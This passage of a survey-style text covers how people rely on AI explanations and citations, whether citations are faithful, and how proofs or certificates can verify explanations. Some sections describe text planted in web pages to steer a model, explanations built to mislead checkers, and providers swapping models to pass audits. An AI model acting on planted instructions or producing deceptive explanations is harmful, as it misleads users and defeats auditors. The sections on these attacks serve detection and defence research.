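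In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. The explanations gave supporting details for an answer but did not claim to show how the model had reached it. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

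| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a checking aid should do. But people with sources averaged 52.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for the AI alone. With about 600 answers behind each average, that difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show complementary performance, where people and the AI together do better than either alone.

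One reason may be that 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because those who did were more careful.

Explanations did help people catch wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, but only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and most people still accepted the wrong answer.

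### How often people check sources

People seem to check answers less often than they say they do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. But when *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people did with 1,976 answers that had citations, they checked the citations in fewer than 10%. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) observed 12 students using nine chatbots. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but even then the rate was only about 12%, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. These were low-stakes tasks, and people might check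 more when a mistake would have more serious consequences.

Citations can change what people believe even when people don't open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Adding links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or made up. Ding and colleagues found that random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Their random links came from other people's questions, and hovering over a link showed its address, so participants may have noticed some mismatches without opening the page.

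Labels have much smaller effects. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed each person a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Answers labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. Whether the label said high or low confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The type of label, including source labels, made very little difference. People couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment measured the effect of seeing sources but not of reading them.

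Trust ratings, like the ratings in the MExGen user study, measure plausibility, so they can't show whether a citation helps people check an output. Irons et al. and Kim et al. provide better evidence because they counted how often people accepted wrong answers.

### Citations that support a statement without causing it

Some systems write an answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. These documents may support the answer, but Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, because the model had not seen the documents when it wrote the answer.

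Two of the user studies added citations after the answers were written. Ding and colleagues sent ChatGPT's answers to a search engine and attached the top results. Kim and colleagues added sources found by Perplexity to answers from ChatGPT. None of these sources could have caused the answers, but in Kim and colleagues' study they still helped people reject wrong ones. This is good evidence for Fok and Weld's claim that a reader checking a fact doesn't need a faithful citation.

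Other systems retrieve documents first and write the answer and citations together, so their citations could be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested one of these, Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered real search questions using five retrieved passages and cited some of them.
2. The researchers took a short statement that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
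3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. A few matching words were often enough for the model to cite a passage, particularly one on the right subject.

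Wallat and colleagues interpret this as post-rationalization, meaning the model cited text that matched an answer it already had. But the added words may also have influenced the answer, which would make citing them partly faithful. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how models generate citations internally.

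Khan and Bhuyan ran a similar test and found lower rates than the 57% above. They add that three search agents learned to search by being rewarded for correct answers, and that their developers reported answer quality but not whether the citations were faithful.

### Checking whether the cause supports the statement

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the two kinds of attribution together. If the sources that caused a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, and used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced each answer. They showed the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. They scored each answer by the model's probability of saying yes.

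These scores separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when the model saw only the influential sentences than when it saw the whole context. The measure of separation was the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

The improvement may have little to do with whether the selected sentences influenced the answer. Language models often have trouble finding information in long texts, so any short, relevant selection might help. The experiment compared the influential sentences only with the full context, not with sentences chosen for their similarity to the answer, which is how Irons and colleagues chose their paragraphs. The checker was also a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would catch more errors.

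ContextCite should help most when the model has misread a sentence, as in the false report of 1,200 deaths, because it should point to that sentence. A search for supporting sentences might find nothing, and the reader would not know whether the claim was false or the search had failed.

Scoring an article's sentences by their influence on a model's statement can't help people catch an error in the article itself, because the sentence that caused the false statement will also support it. The scores may also make a true statement look unsupported if the model recalled it from training. No sentence in the article would then have much influence, so the highest-scoring ones might be irrelevant even if another sentence supports the statement. A low score is therefore a reason to look for support elsewhere before rejecting the statement.

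### Readers need support and developers need causes

A reader checking the death toll needs a reliable source that supports it, preferably with the relevant passage shown beside the claim. It doesn't matter whether the model used that source. The reader may still need the whole text to check a claim about what the summary left out, or one that draws on many parts of the article.

A developer debugging the summary needs to know why the model wrote 1,200. The model may have misread a sentence, copied an error from another document or relied on something it learned in training. Each fault needs a different fix, and a supporting citation can't show which one occurred. Fok and Weld explicitly exclude debugging from their argument, so their case against the importance of faithfulness doesn't apply to it.

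Someone deciding whether to trust a system with future questions also needs to know what caused its output. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the right dose from memory and cites a guideline that happens to agree. A reader can verify that answer against the guideline. But if the guideline changes, the chatbot may keep giving the old dose, whereas one that used the guideline to produce its answer would be more likely to change it.

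People sometimes confuse evidence for an answer with an account of how the model reached it. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that nine treated ChatGPT's responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation implied the information had come from that source. Developers could reduce this confusion by labelling citations "supporting evidence" and saying that an answer is "based on" a document only when they have tested whether removing or changing the document alters the answer.

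## Explanations and security

Most of the tests described so far assume that nobody gains from a wrong explanation. But a company may want to keep its model's workings secret, a bank may want a rejection to look fair, and a stranger may plant text in a web page hoping a model will repeat it. Any of them could choose the explanation, the model or the input to mislead the checker.

### What an explanation reveals

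Schneider describes a study in which people negotiated prices with a language model. They asked the model what criteria it used for its decisions, which a human negotiator might have refused to reveal, and systematically used its answers to get better prices.

This probably worked because the model's answers described its behaviour at least roughly accurately. A false account of its criteria would have protected its side of the negotiation better. The same conflict between accuracy and security affects any test that scores explanations by how well they predict a model, because the explanations that score best are also the most useful to an opponent.

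Explanations can also help someone rebuild a model. Suppose a lender multiplies each of 20 facts about an applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An outsider who sees only the final scores needs at least 20 of them to work out the weights, but one explanation that lists the weights reveals the whole model. A single explanation reveals far less about a language model, which has billions of parameters, but a competitor can collect many outputs, with their reasoning, and train a new model on them.

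Training-data attribution identifies the examples behind an output, which reveals that they were in the training data. If the examples are medical records, that fact alone may be private. An explanation can also reveal facts the model was supposed to withhold. In Schneider's example, a customer-support model needs information about a product, but the company may not want it to explain how the product is made.

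### Hidden reasoning text

Schneider lists "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by keeping its workings secret, as one defence. Providers of closed models can apply it to chain of thought by withholding the text or showing users only a summary. This makes the model harder for competitors to copy, but it also denies outside checkers the full text they need.

Suppose a checker plants a cue in a prompt, the cue changes the answer, and the summary of the reasoning doesn't mention it. The model may have left the cue out of its reasoning, or the summary may have dropped it. An outsider can't tell which happened, so the test is weak evidence about whether the original reasoning was faithful. A provider could show the full reasoning to a few auditors under contract. This would keep competitors from training on it, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

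*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving something about the hidden text without revealing it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Nobody can read the committed values, and the provider can't change them later. For each response, the provider then proves that it holds a record of a computation in which this configuration produced the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. The customer learns nothing beyond what the service already reveals, such as the number of reasoning tokens.

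The proof covers only a random sample of the computation, so it allows some cheating. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computational work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that the common ways to save money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation and would therefore fail. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

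If another model writes the summary that users see, Song's proof doesn't cover the summary unless the provider separately commits to that model. Even a perfect proof would show only where the hidden reasoning came from, so a checker would still have to read the reasoning to find out whether it mentions a planted cue.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

Sarpong and Commey report that someone can give an input attribution almost any pattern of scores while barely changing the model's prediction. A reader who sees only the scores would not notice the manipulation. A checker who can run the model could delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes, but this works only on the model that produced the original output.

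Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that secrecy makes that condition easy to break. A company can use one model to make decisions and another to explain them, or change its model after an audit. In their example, a bank that rejects a loan application has a reason to give an explanation that nobody can dispute, because the applicant could use a true one as evidence of discrimination. Customers could compare many explanations to find contradictions, but few individual customers have more than one.

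Explanations in words can mislead people without any change to the model or its answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this with 205 people recruited from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations to fit set combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

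People said they based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie is partly due to how the researchers divided the cases. People gave their reasons after seeing the answer, and those who had spotted a mistake were probably more likely to cite their own knowledge. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

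The study is weaker evidence about persuasive framing itself. Fan and colleagues used the same explanation templates for right and wrong answers, so their main comparison shows that people's trust persisted despite the errors, but not how much would have persisted with plain explanations. They also measured trust rather than whether people acted on the answers, and few real systems are wrong three quarters of the time.

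### When misplaced trust was highest

People kept the most trust in wrong answers that they would have found hard to check. On the hardest questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The table shows average trust for easy questions and for five subject areas.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
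| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The most effective explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less effective. This is a problem for readers because good explanations often have a neutral tone and citations or statistics too.

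People with less formal education lowered their trust by only 0.19 points when an answer was wrong, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, lowered it by 0.14. Fan and colleagues also count people who trusted AI strongly before the study among the most vulnerable, but that depends on the measure. This group rated wrong answers higher than any other group did (4.61), but it also had the largest gap between its ratings of right answers (5.78) and wrong ones.

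Fan and colleagues propose three defences, none of which they tested:

- Restrict explanations to fixed templates that state how uncertain the answer is.
- Look up every figure and citation, label it as verified or unverifiable, and block or downgrade explanations that contain unverifiable claims.
- Give stronger warnings on difficult questions and in subjects where people are easily misled.

The second has the best support from other research, since Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made people less likely to reject them. But it would not catch an explanation that cites a real source for something irrelevant. Warnings may help less, since the confidence labels Warren and colleagues tested had little effect on people's ratings.

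### Finding planted text in a document

Explanations can also help defend a system. A model that reads web pages may come across text that someone has planted to control its response. Such text can be obvious once a person sees it, but few users read the whole page.

If planted text changed the response, a faithful attribution should give it a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with ContextCite, which scores each source by the effect of removing it. They planted instructions, some written by hand and some produced by an optimisation program. For both kinds, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A search for supporting sentences could miss such text, because an instruction can cause a statement without supporting it.

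The 95% figure does not mean that ContextCite can detect whether an attack has taken place, because every response has a highest-scoring source, and in an ordinary summary it is usually a harmless sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a person inspect the top-ranked sources. That person doesn't have to read the rest of the article, but still has to recognise the planted text. The result also comes from particular attacks, so the method may not work against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

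### What a certificate guarantees

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, provide a guarantee of this kind for a particular type of classifier. It takes many random subsets of the words in a text, has a model label each subset, and chooses the label with the most votes. Each word's score is

score of word i = (1/d) · P(a subset votes for the chosen label | word i is in the subset)

where d is the number of words. If a ten-word review gets a positive label from 80% of the subsets that contain "gorgeous", that word's score is 0.08. The system has already collected the votes, so the scores take almost no extra time. A word that makes no difference still gets a score above zero, because many of the subsets containing it vote for the chosen label anyway. Only the order of the scores is informative.

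The certificate applies when an attacker flips the label by changing a limited number of words. For example, it might guarantee that if an attacker flips the label by changing five words, at least three of them will be among the ten highest-scoring words. This holds because a changed word can affect only the votes of subsets that contain it. The label flips only if the changed words appear in many subsets that vote for the new label, which raises those words' scores.

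The guarantee holds against every possible choice of replacement words, including choices made to hide the change. It has several limits:

- It applies only if the label flips and the attacker changes no more words than the stated number.
- It allows innocent words on the list. A longer list gives a higher guaranteed minimum, but a list of every word would catch every change and tell the reader nothing.
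- Wang and Jia calculate the minimum from the original text, so someone who has received only the altered version can't calculate it.
- They estimate the votes from 10,000 subsets, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence and requires 10,000 runs of the model.

The certificate also doesn't establish that the scores are faithful for unaltered text. Wang and Jia tested that separately by deleting the highest-scoring words. On unaltered long film reviews, deleting the top 20% flipped 74.5% of labels, compared with 33% for Shapley values. But they computed the Shapley values for the underlying model rather than the vote, because the full calculation would have taken too long. Some of the gap may therefore come from explaining a different system.

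To apply the method to the flood summary, a checker would have to summarize thousands of partial articles, label each summary (for example, by whether it mentions deaths), and take a vote over the labels. The guarantee would apply to the result of the vote, not to the one summary the reader has. Wang and Jia leave certificates for other kinds of model to future work.

### Proving that an explanation followed the agreed method

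Yadav and colleagues address the risk that a bank might use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. Their system uses a commitment to hold the bank to one model, and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data (here, the model's weights) is true without revealing the data.

The explanations come from LIME, an older method that works like ContextCite but fits its weighted sum to slightly altered versions of an applicant's record. The largest weights show which features mattered most near that applicant. The process has four steps:

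1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights and to a secret random number. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment.
2. The applicant sends their record and a random number of their own. The two numbers together determine the altered records, so the bank can't choose ones that make it look good.
3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof.
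4. The applicant's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof has to show that the bank ran its committed model on each altered record and fitted the weighted sum correctly. Repeating the fitting inside the proof would be slow, so the bank proves instead that its answer is close to the best possible one:

l(w) − l(w\*) ≤ l(w) − g ≤ ε

Here l(w) is the quantity that the fitting minimises, w\* is the best set of weights, and g is a number guaranteed to be no larger than l(w\*). The bank can prove that the gap between l(w) and g is small without finding w\*.

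With 300 altered records, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. These times and sizes are practical for a bank. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the records had between 14 and 23 features.

*ZK-Value* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to payments for training data. In its example, a marketplace divides $1 million among hospitals according to how much their data is worth to a buyer, and outsiders can check that the marketplace did the calculation as specified. The calculation values whole datasets by their effect on performance on a test set, so it doesn't show which records influenced a particular output.

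### The cost for a language model

In November 2025, *DiFR* described such proofs as impractical for language models in production. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token response would take about 18 days if every token needed a separate proof.

A year later, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* proving a whole 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. For the same number of parameters and tokens, this is 40 to 64 times faster than the earlier system, but still 41 to 50 times slower than running the model.

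These figures cover running the model but not explaining its output. At the full 4,096 tokens, proving ContextCite's usual 32 runs would take about 50 minutes and cost about $2. The actual cost should be lower because the altered articles are shorter than the original. But Sable proves which tokens a model generated, while ContextCite uses the probability of a fixed response. Proving a ContextCite explanation would therefore require extending Sable's proof to cover those probabilities and the fitting of the scores.

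Sable also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The difference is a problem for a checker only if the provider serves the original, because the proof and any explanation based on it then describe a slightly different model.

The proofs themselves can leak information. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights but by default checks only one generated token per proof.

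### Why a valid proof can accompany a false explanation

A proof of this kind shows that someone followed a procedure, but not that the procedure gives faithful explanations. A bank could commit to a method that always names the applicant's income as the reason, and every explanation would come with a valid proof.

LIME can also fail when an applicant is far from qualifying, because the model may reject every altered record too. The fitted sum then has no differences to explain, so the explanation is empty even though the bank did everything correctly. Yadav and colleagues tried a variant that first finds a similar record with the opposite decision. Its explanations were at least as accurate as LIME's, but each proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17.

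A company could also train its model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. The company would then be committed to a corrupted model, and the proofs would still pass. Yadav and colleagues say preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model. They present their system as one of three things a secure explanation needs, along with faithfulness and resistance to manipulation.

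A proof would establish even less about a self-explanation. It could show that a particular model wrote that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it would not make that explanation a more accurate description of what happened in the activations.

Proofs could be more useful to a checker if providers applied them to the tests instead of the explanations. An outsider can already ask a closed model for 20 summaries of the flood article and 20 of a version without the police sentence, then count how many give the death toll. But the outsider can't rule out that different models wrote the two sets, or that the provider treated the test differently from ordinary requests. Proofs tied to one commitment would show that the same model wrote both sets. If ordinary users' responses also came with proofs tied to that commitment, they would rule out special treatment of the test. At Sable's prices,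 proofs for all 40 summaries would cost less than $3.
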